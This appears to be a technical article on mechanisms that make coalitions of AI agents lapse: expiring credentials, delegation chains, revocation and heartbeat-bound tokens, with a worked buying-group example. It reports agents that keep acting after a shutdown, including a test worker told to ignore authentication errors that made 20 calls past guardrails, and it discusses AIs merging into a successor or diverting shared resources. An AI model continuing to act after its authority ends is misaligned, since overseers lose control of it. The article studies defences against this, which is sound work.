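# Technical Mechanisms That Make Coalitions of AI Agents Lapse Automatically

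## What a coalition of AI agents is and what it means for it to lapse

A coalition of AI agents is a set of AI agents that act for different people or organisations, called their principals, and share authority, money or machinery. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, such as placing orders, writing code or paying bills. The members may stay separate and pool only some of what they have, or they may set up a joint agent, a single AI system that acts for all of them. A coalition lapses when its authority ends because nobody renewed it. Engineers can make this happen automatically, mostly with tools already used in computer security and finance: credentials with an expiry date, signals that must keep arriving, signing keys that need fresh approval, and programs that release money at a deadline.

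Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose *MPAC*, a standard for agents with different owners. They call a group of agents "multi-principal" if at least two independent principals have an agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Their examples include two engineers' coding agents editing the same files, a family's agents planning a holiday, and two legal teams' agents drafting a contract. The two main existing standards, one for connecting an agent to tools and one for delegating tasks between agents, both assume a single owner. That owner can settle any dispute, but in a multi-principal group no one has that authority.

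How the arrangement ends also depends on who owns the agents. A company that owns ten agents can switch them all off at any time. Ten independent owners must either agree to end the arrangement or have agreed beforehand on what happens if they never decide, and an automatic lapse is an advance agreement of this kind.

### Ten people and a million dollars

Suppose ten small-shop owners each have an AI agent that buys stock. The ten agents form a joint agent to buy in bulk, and each owner pays in $100,000, giving it a treasury of $1,000,000. The joint agent has a bank account, rents computers from a cloud host and places orders with suppliers' agents. It shows all of them credentials that identify it as acting for the ten. The bank, the host and the suppliers' agents are relying parties, which means they check the credentials before they deal with the joint agent.

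The coalition's authority lasts for a term of 90 days. The principals can start a new term by signing a renewal before the current one ends. If they don't, the authority lapses. How many of the ten principals must sign is a separate and important choice.

The example is invented, but its parts are plausible. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that agents' wallets may be able to move money, negotiate terms and enter transactions without a human, but that existing US law cannot hold the agents responsible for mistakes. Somebody else, most likely the ten shopkeepers, would therefore have to bear the losses from a bad purchase on day 120. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as already transacting at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. It predicts that, unless people design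 it otherwise, an economy of such agents will emerge by itself and be closely tied to the human one.

### Why agents might combine

The most obvious reason is cost. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is drastically reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Qian and colleagues measured a small part of this effect, the time spent on coordination. Three agents reviewed code that spanned several modules, first with a human passing work between them in turn and then under the proposed standard. Coordination time fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, and total time from about 132 to 27 seconds. The agents took about as long as before to make their own decisions, so nearly all of the gain came from less waiting. This was a single benchmark with three agents, and no money was at stake.

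*trade or merge?* (Wei Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, makes a much older and more radical argument. It starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees serve their own ends at the owners' expense. Dai thought that two AIs would face the same choice but would find merging much more attractive. They could build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to check the new one only once, during construction, and there would be no employees to watch afterward. AIs that can rewrite themselves could instead each adopt the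 common goal, provided that somebody, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify the change. Dai also suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

*Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dai, 2009) quotes a procedure from Tim Freeman, another member of the list, for entity A to prove to entity B that it runs a certain source code. A agrees to be replaced by a new entity, A′. A and B jointly monitor the manufacture of A′, and both see which code goes into it. Then A shuts down and gives all its resources to A′.

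This procedure was later called "secure joint construction", and it extends easily to mergers. A and B bargain over a shared way to make decisions, build one successor while both watch, hand over everything to it and shut down. To remove the temptation to cheat at the handover, they can design the successor to carry out the joint plan only if both agents hand over everything. If only one agent does so, the successor behaves exactly as that agent would have. Dai thought Freeman's procedure took a lot of resources and might be worth using only when the stakes are high.

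The final step is a problem for a coalition with an end date, because once A has given everything away and shut down, it can't take anything back. If the ten shopkeepers' agents merged like this, the joint agent would lose its authority on day 91 and the ten principals would have no agents. So the members of a coalition that is meant to lapse have to survive its formation, either by continuing to run or as copies that their principals can restart. A record of who contributed what also has to exist outside the joint agent.

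A serious objection to this whole picture is that the AIs may have no explicit goals to merge. Dai's argument works best for a machine with a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every outcome. Current agents run on neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Any goals such a network has may be spread across those numbers in a form nobody can read, mixed in with everything else the network does. One reply is that the agents don't need a formula, because they could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values. That seems right, but it gives up much of the advantage of merging, which came from needing only a single reliable check. Nobody yet knows how to check an opaque network that thoroughly. An agent would also have a motive to exaggerate what it wants before the merger, to get a larger weight in the average.

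Engineers already merge neural networks, but in a different sense of the word. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) presents a method for combining separately trained agents, such as one for coding and one for memory tasks, into a single model. The merged coding-and-memory agent had a higher average score than those produced by other merging methods, and it beat the original coding agent on one benchmark. The method combines the agents' skills, but it involves no bargaining between owners and takes no one's interests into account.

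Even with explicit goals, averaging them can give odd results. Less than two months after the first message, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out that two AIs which are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unwilling to merge into another rational AI and yet willing to merge into one that the theory would call irrational. The treasury shows how such a thing can happen. Write x₁ to x₁₀ for the dollars that each of the ten people ends up with, and suppose that the joint agent tries to make

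w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

as large as possible, where the w's are the weights and the x's add up to $1,000,000. If one person's weight is even slightly larger than the rest, the best answer is to give that person the entire million. If all the weights are equal, every division scores the same and the agent has no reason to prefer $100,000 each. (The trouble goes away if an extra dollar counts for less the more a person already has, but then the ten have to agree on how much less.) It is simpler for them to write the shares down as a rule and keep that rule out of the joint agent's hands. Most of the mechanisms for automatic lapse work like this. They put limits around the joint agent and do not depend on what it wants.

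### What holds a coalition together

A coalition consists of several things at once, and they do not all end in the same way.

| What the members share | In the example | Can it lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Signed statements that the joint agent acts for the ten | Yes. Relying parties stop accepting them after a date |
| Keys | The secret numbers with which the joint agent signs its orders | In part. The key still produces signatures, but relying parties can stop accepting them |
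| Treasury | $1,000,000 at the bank | In part. Authority to spend can lapse, but somebody has to send the money back |
| Running software | The joint agent's program on rented computers | In part. Permission to run can lapse, but the host has to stop the program |
| Shared knowledge | Suppliers' prices, each shop's sales figures | No |
| Mutual understandings | Each agent's expectation that the others will keep buying together | No |

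How much a lapse achieves depends on which of these held the coalition together. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a corporation run by AIs, where the first four matter most. Two copies of the same model can have quite different aims, for instance if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, so being the same model does not make them allies. The corporation's resources bring them together. The AI that first holds the keys has good reason to grant broad permissions only to AIs it is confident share its aims. Others can work under narrow permissions in return for using a small share of the resources for their own purposes. Such a coalition would probably break up quickly once the permissions and the money stopped.

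Other coalitions might outlast their credentials. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies when several agents count as one, and one of its examples has two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and both try to maximise the same payoff. Under the right conditions, a model with a single agent that picks both numbers can stand in for the model with two, even though nobody has built a joint agent or opened a joint account. If the ten shopkeepers' agents have come to want the same thing and know how the others will act, they may keep acting as a bloc after every credential has expired, and they may find it easy to form a new coalition.

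### Lapse and revocation, passive and active

Authority can also end by revocation, when somebody acts to withdraw it. If the principals fail to act because they are inattentive, ill or quarrelling, a coalition that lasts until revoked will continue, while one that needs renewal will end. Revocation also requires somebody to notice the problem, have the right to act on it, and get notice to every relying party in time. A lapse doesn't require this notice because the relying parties know the date from the beginning.

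Lapse also has drawbacks. It ends a coalition that all ten people wanted to keep if they forget to sign by the deadline. It is also slow. If the joint agent starts buying unwanted things on day 40, it will keep buying them for another 50 days until the term runs out, so the ten would want a way to revoke the agent's authority sooner.

A lapse can be passive or active. It is passive when other parties merely stop accepting something, such as an expired credential. On day 91, a supplier's agent sees that the joint agent's credential has expired and refuses its order, and the bank refuses a payment instruction for the same reason. Nobody has to trigger the lapse at the deadline, but the relying parties do have to check the date. A supplier that never checks will keep filling orders.

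Active dissolution requires someone to carry out a step, and it is harder to automate than passive lapse. A coalition that has only passive lapse ends up with frozen money and a joint agent that is still running. The bank's refusal leaves whatever remains of the million dollars in the account. To return it to the ten people, someone must settle the bills for goods already on their way, work out the shares and make ten payments. The joint agent's program keeps running on the rented computers, with all its stored information, until the host shuts it down.

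### Coalitions that outlived their members

Computer-security researchers have studied a closely related problem, with organisations instead of AI agents. Between about 2001 and 2005, a group around Virgil Gligor and Himanshu Khurana studied what they called dynamic coalitions, which were networks of independent organisations that shared files and programs and whose members could join or leave over time. The group was based mainly at the University of Maryland, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

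In an example from *A Model for Access Negotiations in Dynamic Coalitions* (Khurana and Gligor, 2003), three airlines pool six types of route. Each airline privately owns resources such as its routes, and the three jointly own others, such as an auditing program that checks whether everyone sticks to the agreed prices. An airline that leaves takes its routes with it. If the members agreed at the outset that the auditing program was vital, the departing airline cannot take it, and the others keep using it. When a majority expels a member, Khurana and Gligor treat the result as a new coalition without that member, although a contract might let the expelled member withdraw what it had contributed.

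*Integrated Security Services for Dynamic Coalitions* (Khurana, Gavrila and colleagues, 2003) describes a joint authority that enforced this. The authority issued the certificates that gave access to joint resources. Each member held a share of its signing key, and all of them had to take part in signing each certificate, so no single member could change the rules or take a joint asset for itself.

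Bobba, Gavrila and colleagues (2005), in *Administering Access Control in Dynamic Coalitions*, built the tools and timed them. Setting up a coalition of three organisations took 84 minutes, not counting the negotiations. Adding a fourth took 88 minutes, and removing one from a coalition of four took 17. Removal was quick because the researchers assumed that a leaver gives up its piece of the key. That assumption is safe only until more than half of the members who created the key (six in a coalition of ten) have left, because the leavers could then compromise the key together.

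All of this made persistence the default, for good reasons. Bobba and colleagues wanted a county's emergency service to be able to join three intelligence agencies for one threat and leave afterwards without anyone having to rebuild the coalition. A member that could withdraw a joint asset at will could also use that threat to extract concessions from the others. But under the same rules, a shopkeeper who left the ten-member buying group would keep their agent and shop but get none of the $100,000, unless the contract provided otherwise. A fixed term partly avoids both problems because it ends the arrangement for everybody on the same day and lets no single member break it up early.

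The 2005 system did make users' certificates lapse automatically. When a user asked for a page, the web server checked the signature on the user's certificate, then its expiry time, then a list of revoked certificates. But the joint authority could go on signing new certificates for as long as its members kept their pieces of the key.

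## Credentials and certificates that expire

In the 2005 coalition system, the web server checked a certificate's expiry time as well as its signature. Comparing the expiry time with a clock is the simplest way to make a coalition lapse, and several more complex mechanisms rely on it.

A credential is a signed statement that the holder of a certain key may do certain things between two dates. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes the SPKI certificate format, which has five fields: the issuer, the subject, whether the subject may pass the permission on, the permission itself, and the validity dates. The issuer and subject are usually public keys. The owner of a public key signs with a matching private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

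Suppose that the ten shopkeepers issue one credential with a key they control together. It works like this:

1. The joint agent creates a pair of keys and sends the ten its public key.
2. The ten sign a statement that the holder of this key may order and pay for stock on their behalf from day 1 to the end of day 90.
3. The joint agent writes an order to a supplier, signs it with its private key and attaches the credential.
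4. The supplier checks that the ten signed the credential, that the key named in it signed the order, that the permission covers the order, and that today's date is between the two dates.

On day 91, a joint agent with a 90-day credential can still sign orders, because nothing inside it has changed. The expiry takes effect when the supplier checks the credential's end date against a clock, and this is the only check that fails.

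The supplier doesn't have to contact the shopkeepers to do this. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) gives a similar description of the JSON Web Token, the most widely deployed type of access token. The token contains a subject, a set of permissions, an issuer, an intended audience and an expiry time, and a server can verify it without keeping a record of it.

If the supplier's clock is two days slow, the supplier will accept the joint agent's orders until day 92. Those two extra days are an overrun, a period when authority still works after it should have ended. Leaving out the end date is worse, because under SPKI's rules a certificate without one never expires.

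### Why the web is moving to shorter lifetimes

Websites use certificates to prove to a browser that they control their domain names. If a thief steals a site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but it must then notify every browser. Ellison compared early revocation lists to the printed books of bad account numbers that supermarkets once kept at the checkout, where clerks used the old book until a new one arrived. An attacker could therefore keep a revoked certificate working by blocking delivery of the new list, without breaking any cryptography.

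SPKI's remedy was to put dates on the revocation lists too. A relying party had to hold a current list before it could accept a certificate that depended on one, and a new list could not take effect until the old one expired. In choosing how long each list lasted, the issuer was also deciding how long others could keep acting on a statement it knew was false. Ellison expected issuers to set this period through risk management, probably based on the money at stake. An issuer that must keep sending fresh lists may as well issue short-lived certificates, which leave relying parties with fewer signatures to check.

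The web has been slow to adopt short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, now offers some that last 160 hours, a little under a week. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* explains that revocation is unreliable, so many relying parties stay exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. A 160-hour certificate cuts the longest possible exposure by a factor of more than 13. But site owners have to opt in, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these certificates the default, because not everyone has automated renewal.

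The default lifetime is also falling, from 90 days to 64 in 2027 and 45 in 2028, according to Let's Encrypt. Industry rules are forcing this change by lowering the maximum lifetime. The schedule reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will cut it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 from 15 March 2029. Wilson (2024) explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that a 47-day maximum lets issuers offer 45-day certificates without reaching the limit, and site owners who renew after two-thirds of the lifetime can then renew every 30 days.

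Let's Encrypt currently lets a site owner prove control of a domain once and reuse that proof for 30 days to obtain certificates. By 2028 it will shorten this period to 7 hours. This less visible change may matter more for coalitions, because short-lived credentials do not make a coalition lapse if the issuer keeps renewing them on old evidence. If a server gave the joint agent a new six-day credential every week because of signatures that the ten shopkeepers made on day 1, a thief would have little time to use a stolen credential, but the coalition would continue even if the shopkeepers never renewed their consent.

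### Shorter still for agents

Most proposals for AI agents use much shorter lifetimes than the web does. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity standard for agents, recommends tokens that last less than an hour over any system for revoking them. If an agent starts a sub-agent to do part of a job, the sub-agent's token typically lasts a few minutes. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, limits a grant at the top of a chain to 24 hours. A human must approve each of these grants, and neither the agent's own principal nor another agent can do so. A 90-day coalition under that rule would need at least 90 approvals.

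The case for such short lives is that an agent can do a lot before anyone hears that its authority has gone. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a token may stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have changed, and that the services which accept it usually have no direct channel back to the issuer. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a way to budget for the damage. If an agent performs v operations an hour, its token lasts T hours and news of a withdrawal takes d hours to arrive, allow for

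v × (T + d)

operations on stale authority. If the joint agent places 20 orders an hour and news takes six minutes, a one-hour token allows up to 22 unwanted orders. A 160-hour token allows about 3,200.

Even a credential that expires after an hour may last too long. According to *AI Identity*, ordinary expiry is too coarse for agents whose actions can spread quickly through a series of tools. The paper describes a protocol in which issuers notify relying parties of a revocation as it happens. The ten would need something like this to stop the joint agent early, but not for a planned lapse.

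The coalition therefore needs two expiry periods. Shopkeepers won't sign 2,160 hourly tokens in a term, but they can sign one 90-day credential and let software issue hourly tokens under it, as long as those tokens become invalid when the credential does.

### The earliest parent sets the date

When the holder of a credential uses it to issue another, the original is the parent and the new one is the child. SPKI combines their dates by taking the later start and the earlier end:

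start = max(start₁, start₂)

end = min(end₁, end₂)

In a longer chain, the relying party applies the same rule at each link, so the whole chain stops being valid as soon as any credential in it expires.

If the joint agent gives a purchasing sub-agent a 30-day credential on day 80, that credential expires on day 110. A supplier that follows the rule compares day 110 with day 90 and stops accepting the sub-agent's orders after day 90. A supplier that checks only the sub-agent's credential will keep filling orders until day 110, which is 20 days too long.

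*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the condition that a child credential must expire no later than its parent, t_end(child) ≤ t_end(parent), and PCM's signing service will not issue a child that breaks it. Under AIP, the relying party checks the chain and rejects it if any link would extend the expiry. SPKI ignores the extra time instead, but rejection has the advantage of bringing the attempt to somebody's attention.

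Veski and colleagues use macaroons, a type of token that lets holders add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer runs a secret number and the token's first line through a one-way function to get a short code. To add a restriction, a holder runs the existing code and the new line through the function, then passes on the token with only the new code. A sub-agent can add "until day 85" this way without asking anyone. It can't delete "until day 90", because that would require the earlier code, which it can't recover by running the function backwards. In their tests, narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than getting a narrower one from a central server.

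The relying party also has to repeat the check. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a checker that goes through the chain from the last credential to the first and accepts it only if every link is valid at the same moment. The checker never relies on a stored result. A bank that checked the joint agent's chain at 11 p.m. on day 90 and stored the result for a day would pay the agent's bills until 11 p.m. on day 91.

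The rule also limits what an attacker gains by taking over a sub-agent. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the attacker gets only the permissions that have not yet expired, and a sub-agent's permissions cannot outlast those of its parents.

But all of this applies only to credentials inside the chain. If the joint agent opens an account with a cloud host on day 10, the host may give it an ordinary API key, a kind of password for programs. That key has no parent credential and usually no end date, so it will still work on day 91. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list the missing end date among the weaknesses of such keys, which their owners revoke by hand and irregularly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found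 almost no work on retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses. This is probably the easiest gap to leave by accident in a coalition's expiry dates. The ten could choose a host that agrees to accept only keys derived from their own credential, if they can find one.

### Authority with several parents

So far the ten have signed a single credential together. In practice, each might sign a separate credential for the joint agent, which then has ten parents. This raises the question of what happens when one parent's authority ends and nine remain, which doesn't come up for an agent with a single owner.

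VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues built, is for withdrawing one agent's authority over another, and it gives a clear answer. It treats delegation as a network of arrows that start from trusted roots. An agent stays active as long as it can be reached from a root by at least one path of valid arrows. If G is the network and e is the arrow that somebody withdraws, the agents that lose their authority are

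reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

or, in words, those that a root could reach before the withdrawal and none can reach after it. In their basic example, agents A and B have both delegated to C. If A withdraws, C carries on under B.

If one of the ten shopkeepers withdraws on day 30, nine paths of authority still lead to the joint agent, so no agent loses authority. The joint agent keeps operating as before until all ten withdraw, and it can still spend the departed shopkeeper's $100,000 unless each credential covers only its signer's share.

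Liu and colleagues intended this rule for an agent that several clients have hired independently, though it would be a strange rule for a joint treasury. A translation agent with two clients, for example, should not stop working for one because the other has left. They tested 320 withdrawals in which the shared agent had another valid parent. In every test, the usual method, which cuts off everything below the withdrawn arrow, stopped the shared agent, while VERA kept it running. They state that their rule does not cover arrangements in which all the parents, or a certain number of them, must approve.

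Under SPKI, the bank's access rule can name ten keys and a number K, and the bank then accepts the joint agent only if it presents valid chains from K of the ten. The bank honors the agent's authority only while all K chains are valid. Since the joint agent chooses which chains to present, it will choose those that expire last, so its authority ends on the K-th latest of the ten end dates. K = 1 gives VERA's rule, and K = 10 requires valid chains from all ten keys.

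Suppose that eight shopkeepers sign until day 90, one cautiously signs until day 60, and one signs until day 120 by mistake.

| Rule | Authority ends | Withdrawals needed to end it sooner | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | Day 120 | 10 | One careless signer can prolong it for everybody, and leaving has no effect |
| Seven of ten | Day 90 | 4 | Up to three people can be outvoted while their money stays in |
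| All ten | Day 60 | 1 | One hostile, absent-minded or ill member can end it |

For a coalition that should lapse when support for it fades, the middle rule looks best. It still works if one key is lost or one date is wrong, but it becomes more fragile as members leave. Once three have withdrawn, each of the remaining seven has a veto and can use it to bargain. The relying parties must also agree on how many signatures to require. If the bank requires seven and a supplier accepts one, the joint agent can keep placing orders that it has no authority to pay for.

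Software can also fail to revoke an agent when several of its parents withdraw at once. Suppose A and B, the only parents of C, withdraw at the same moment, and the software works out the effect of each withdrawal separately. C would keep running if only one of them left, so the software revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 such combinations in random networks, and in about 21% of them this method missed at least one agent it should have revoked. They warn that the problem comes up when a whole arrangement is being wound down. If ten credentials all expire at midnight on day 90, for example, the software has to consider all ten together.

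Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, offer a more general way to record the rule. For each piece of work, they list every minimal set of parents that could authorise it. VERA's rule gives ten sets of one, unanimity gives one set of ten, and seven-of-ten gives 120 sets of seven. The record also shows which set the work relied on. If a member of that set leaves, the work may continue only after a fresh decision moves it to a set without that member. Without this step, an agent could start a purchase on a departing parent's authority and finish it on another parent's.

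### Work in progress at the deadline

An agent usually has work under way when its term ends. On day 89 the joint agent might order $40,000 worth of stock for delivery on day 93 and tell the bank to pay on day 95. The supplier and the bank both find its credential valid when they receive these instructions. Whether the payment goes through depends on whether the bank checks the credential again on day 95.

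Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that revocation can do less as an operation advances. It can block a request that the agent has not yet sent. Revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request that a service has already accepted, so somebody has to get the service to stop it. Information that has already reached its recipient cannot be recalled. Zhou and Zhang are writing about revocation, but expiry has the same limits.

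Zhu and Wang give an example of a task that continues after every sign indicates it has shut down. A program works for two clients, and its work for the first has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller asks for the task to stop and gets a confirmation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and another worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a real transaction. Shutting down the shared worker as well would be the wrong remedy, because the second client is still entitled to use it. Timers, automatic retries and sub-agents with their own credentials can all cause the same problem.

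Their solution first retires the old authority in a central ledger, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then installs a fence, which checks each action at the point where it becomes final and rejects any that still relies on the retired authority. The providers account for every leftover item, which must have finished, ended without effect, become final before the fence went up, or moved to somebody else's valid authority. They also have to match the messages they sent one another, because two providers can each truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. Finally, a verifier reports that the authority is dead, that it is still alive, or that the evidence is insufficient, and never counts silence or a timeout as success.

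In the tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the authority but had no fence. Runs with a fence blocked the action, even after a restart. These were small scripted tests with no real bank or cloud host, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but give little evidence of how many providers would adopt it. If a provider offers no way to inspect its queue or install a fence, the verdict stays at "insufficient evidence". The method also doesn't undo anything that became final before the fence.

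An expiry date can act as a fence if the provider checks it immediately before acting. A bank that checks the date when it sends the money will stop the payment on day 95, but one that checks only when it receives the instruction will let the payment through. The stricter check protects the treasury but leaves the supplier unpaid for a delivery it made on day 93 to a customer that had been entitled to order. The ten shopkeepers may well still owe the $40,000.

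Part of the difficulty is that a token may not last as long as its task. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after the task is done or expire in the middle of it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose limiting sensitive permissions to the duration of the immediate task. This would keep permissions from outlasting the task, but somebody would have to know when the task is over. Asking people to reauthorise more often deals with tokens that expire too early, but Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad standing approval.

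A coalition with a fixed term can more simply stop starting new work before the term ends. The ten could let the joint agent place new orders until day 75 and pay for existing ones until day 90. The earliest-parent rule allows this, since a child may always expire before its parent. They would lose 15 days of buying in every term, and the approach works only if deliveries and payments normally take less than 15 days.

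Some outcomes will still be uncertain. If the joint agent sends a payment two minutes before midnight on day 90 and the connection drops, the bank will refuse a second attempt on day 91, but that refusal doesn't show whether the first one went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request under a fixed identifier, treating the money as possibly spent, and asking the service what happened. The joint agent can't ask because its own credentials have all expired, so either the ten must sign a separate credential in advance that only allows reading the account after day 90, or one of them has to call the bank.

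## Heartbeats and dead-man switches

A 90-day credential stays valid for its full term even if all ten shopkeepers lose interest in the first week. Heartbeats can end the joint agent's authority sooner. Each shopkeeper regularly sends a short, signed and dated message, and relying parties stop accepting the credential when the messages stop.

### Leases

The approach goes back to research on file storage. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the lease as a way for workstations on a network to keep local copies of files without ever using an outdated one. A lease is a right that runs out after a set time unless the holder extends it. A workstation that fetches a program from the server also gets a lease on it, for example for 10 seconds. If someone opens the program again after 5 seconds, the workstation uses its own copy without checking with the server. After 10 seconds, it must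 check with the server before using its copy. The server can't install a new version until each workstation with a lease has agreed or its lease has run out.

A crashed workstation can therefore delay an update by at most 10 seconds, and the server can proceed without diagnosing the failure. Andrew, another file system of the time, in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a notification was lost, a workstation could keep using old data until its next routine check, up to 10 minutes later. Revocation can fail in the same way because it also depends on a message arriving.

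Short leases require extra messages. Using a record of real file access, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a 10-second lease would cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level under constant checking, and that longer leases would reduce it little further. But their workstation read files almost once a second, so people who check on a buying group once a week need a much longer lease.

A workstation can also extend its leases before anyone needs the files. This saves waiting, but Gray and Cheriton pointed out that an idle workstation will then keep extending leases on files nobody is using. A coalition whose software renewed its authority automatically would likewise keep renewing it when nobody was using it.

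### A credential that needs a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, adapts the lease to AI agents that start other agents. In the motivating example, a coding agent sends out 50 sub-agents to patch software, each with a one-hour token. The coding agent starts to introduce security flaws and its operator shuts it down, but the 50 sub-agents keep changing the software until their tokens expire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the same hazard and recommends that an interruption of the parent agent should reach the agents below it. Under Deochake's protocol, no signal has to reach them. It works in four steps:

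1. The parent agent has a main secret key. From this it computes a pair of keys used only for heartbeats, and another secret from which it derives each child's private key. The child's credential contains a short code computed from the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's identifier, which ties the child to that parent.
2. The parent divides time into numbered intervals of length Δh. At time t the interval number is ⌊t/Δh⌋, which means t/Δh rounded down. In each interval the parent signs the current number and sends the result to its children. This is the heartbeat.
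3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent enough, that the parent signed it, that the code in the credential matches this parent and child, and that the child signed the random number.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check still works if the service loses its network connection to the parent. A thief who copies a child's private key and its latest heartbeat can use them only until that heartbeat is too old.

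A parent can also cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. This seems weak against agents that cooperate, because every child receives the same heartbeat and a sibling could pass it on. A shopkeeper who wants to leave the coalition but keep their shop's agent running would need to send separate heartbeats for the coalition and the agent, each labeled with its purpose.

### How long authority outlasts the last heartbeat

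Suppose a service accepts heartbeats up to an age of Wmax, a whole number of intervals, and the parent stops at time t_r. The parent's last heartbeat carries the number e = ⌊t_r/Δh⌋. Because e is rounded down, e × Δh is no later than t_r.

The service accepts this heartbeat as long as its own interval number is no more than e + Wmax/Δh. Acceptance ends when the next interval begins, at

(e + Wmax/Δh + 1) × Δh = e × Δh + Wmax + Δh ≤ t_r + Wmax + Δh

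on the service's clock. If that clock is slow by up to ε, the true time may be later by ε. The overrun W therefore has the limit

W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε.

The extra Δh comes from counting in whole intervals, since the service keeps accepting the oldest permitted heartbeat until the current interval is over.

Deochake recommends sending a heartbeat every 10 seconds and accepting each one for 30, which limits the overrun to 40 seconds plus the clock error. People can't sign that often. If the shopkeepers sign weekly and relying parties accept each heartbeat for three weeks, the overrun is at most 21 + 7 = 28 days, and a clock error of a few minutes is negligible.

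If all ten stop signing on day 10, the joint agent's authority ends by day 38 instead of day 90. If they stop on day 80, the credential expires first, on day 90. The coalition still needs that end date because heartbeats alone would keep it going for as long as people, or their software, kept sending them.

The limit also leaves out the time an operator takes to notice that an agent is misbehaving and decide to shut down its parent. Deochake adds this delay to the overrun to get the total exposure. Weekly signatures partly avoid the delay, because a shopkeeper who loses interest will probably stop signing.

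### What the tests found

Deochake tested the protocol on a single workstation. Some of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is much weaker than current models. These agents read and wrote files, reviewed code, queried databases and ran commands in a closed test environment.

| Test | Predicted limit | Measured overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every second | 5 s | 4.68 s |
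| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 8 s | 7.8 s |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 s | 39.2 s |
| Parent, child and grandchild | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| 49 AI agents on four levels | 20 s | 16.0 s |

The test with a grandchild exceeded the limit by 0.16 seconds. Deochake counts it as passed, and a short wait between attempts could account for the excess. The 49 agents were one root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, services refused all 48 others within the limit. As with expiry dates, this works only if the service checks every level of the chain.

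Another test counted the tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, that agents make during an overrun. Deochake killed the agent in charge while five workers were making calls continuously. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls over the next 44.7 seconds, and at that rate would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterward. Deochake also told a worker to ignore all authentication errors and keep working. With guardrails, which are filters on what a model reads and writes, it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed.

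The paper's claimed 90-fold reduction in overrun is from one hour, the lifetime of a token, to 40 seconds. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the reduction is only 7.5-fold. It is more important that the check works without the model's cooperation. However, a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have looked hard for a service that skips the check.

When messages are lost, heartbeats also cause false denials, in which a service refuses an agent whose parent is still running. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 intervals of 10 seconds, with heartbeats accepted for 30 seconds. Services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when 10% of messages were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. Accepting heartbeats for only 10 seconds raised the rate at 10% loss from 0.15% to 1.11%. Under the 30-second limit, an agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row to be out of date, and the chance of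 that at 10% loss is only 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Most of the difference between this and the simulated 0.15% probably comes from agents that missed the first heartbeat and had no earlier one to fall back on.

These figures assume that each message goes missing independently. In a second simulation, each agent passed heartbeats on to three random others. Services then refused about 11% of attempts, however few messages went missing, because about 11 of the 100 agents had no route to the source.

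A grace period reduces false denials, but each extra interval of grace lengthens the overrun by Δh. Sending every heartbeat by two separate routes does not lengthen the overrun, and it cut false denials to 0.01% at a 10% loss rate.

### Clocks, keys and the root

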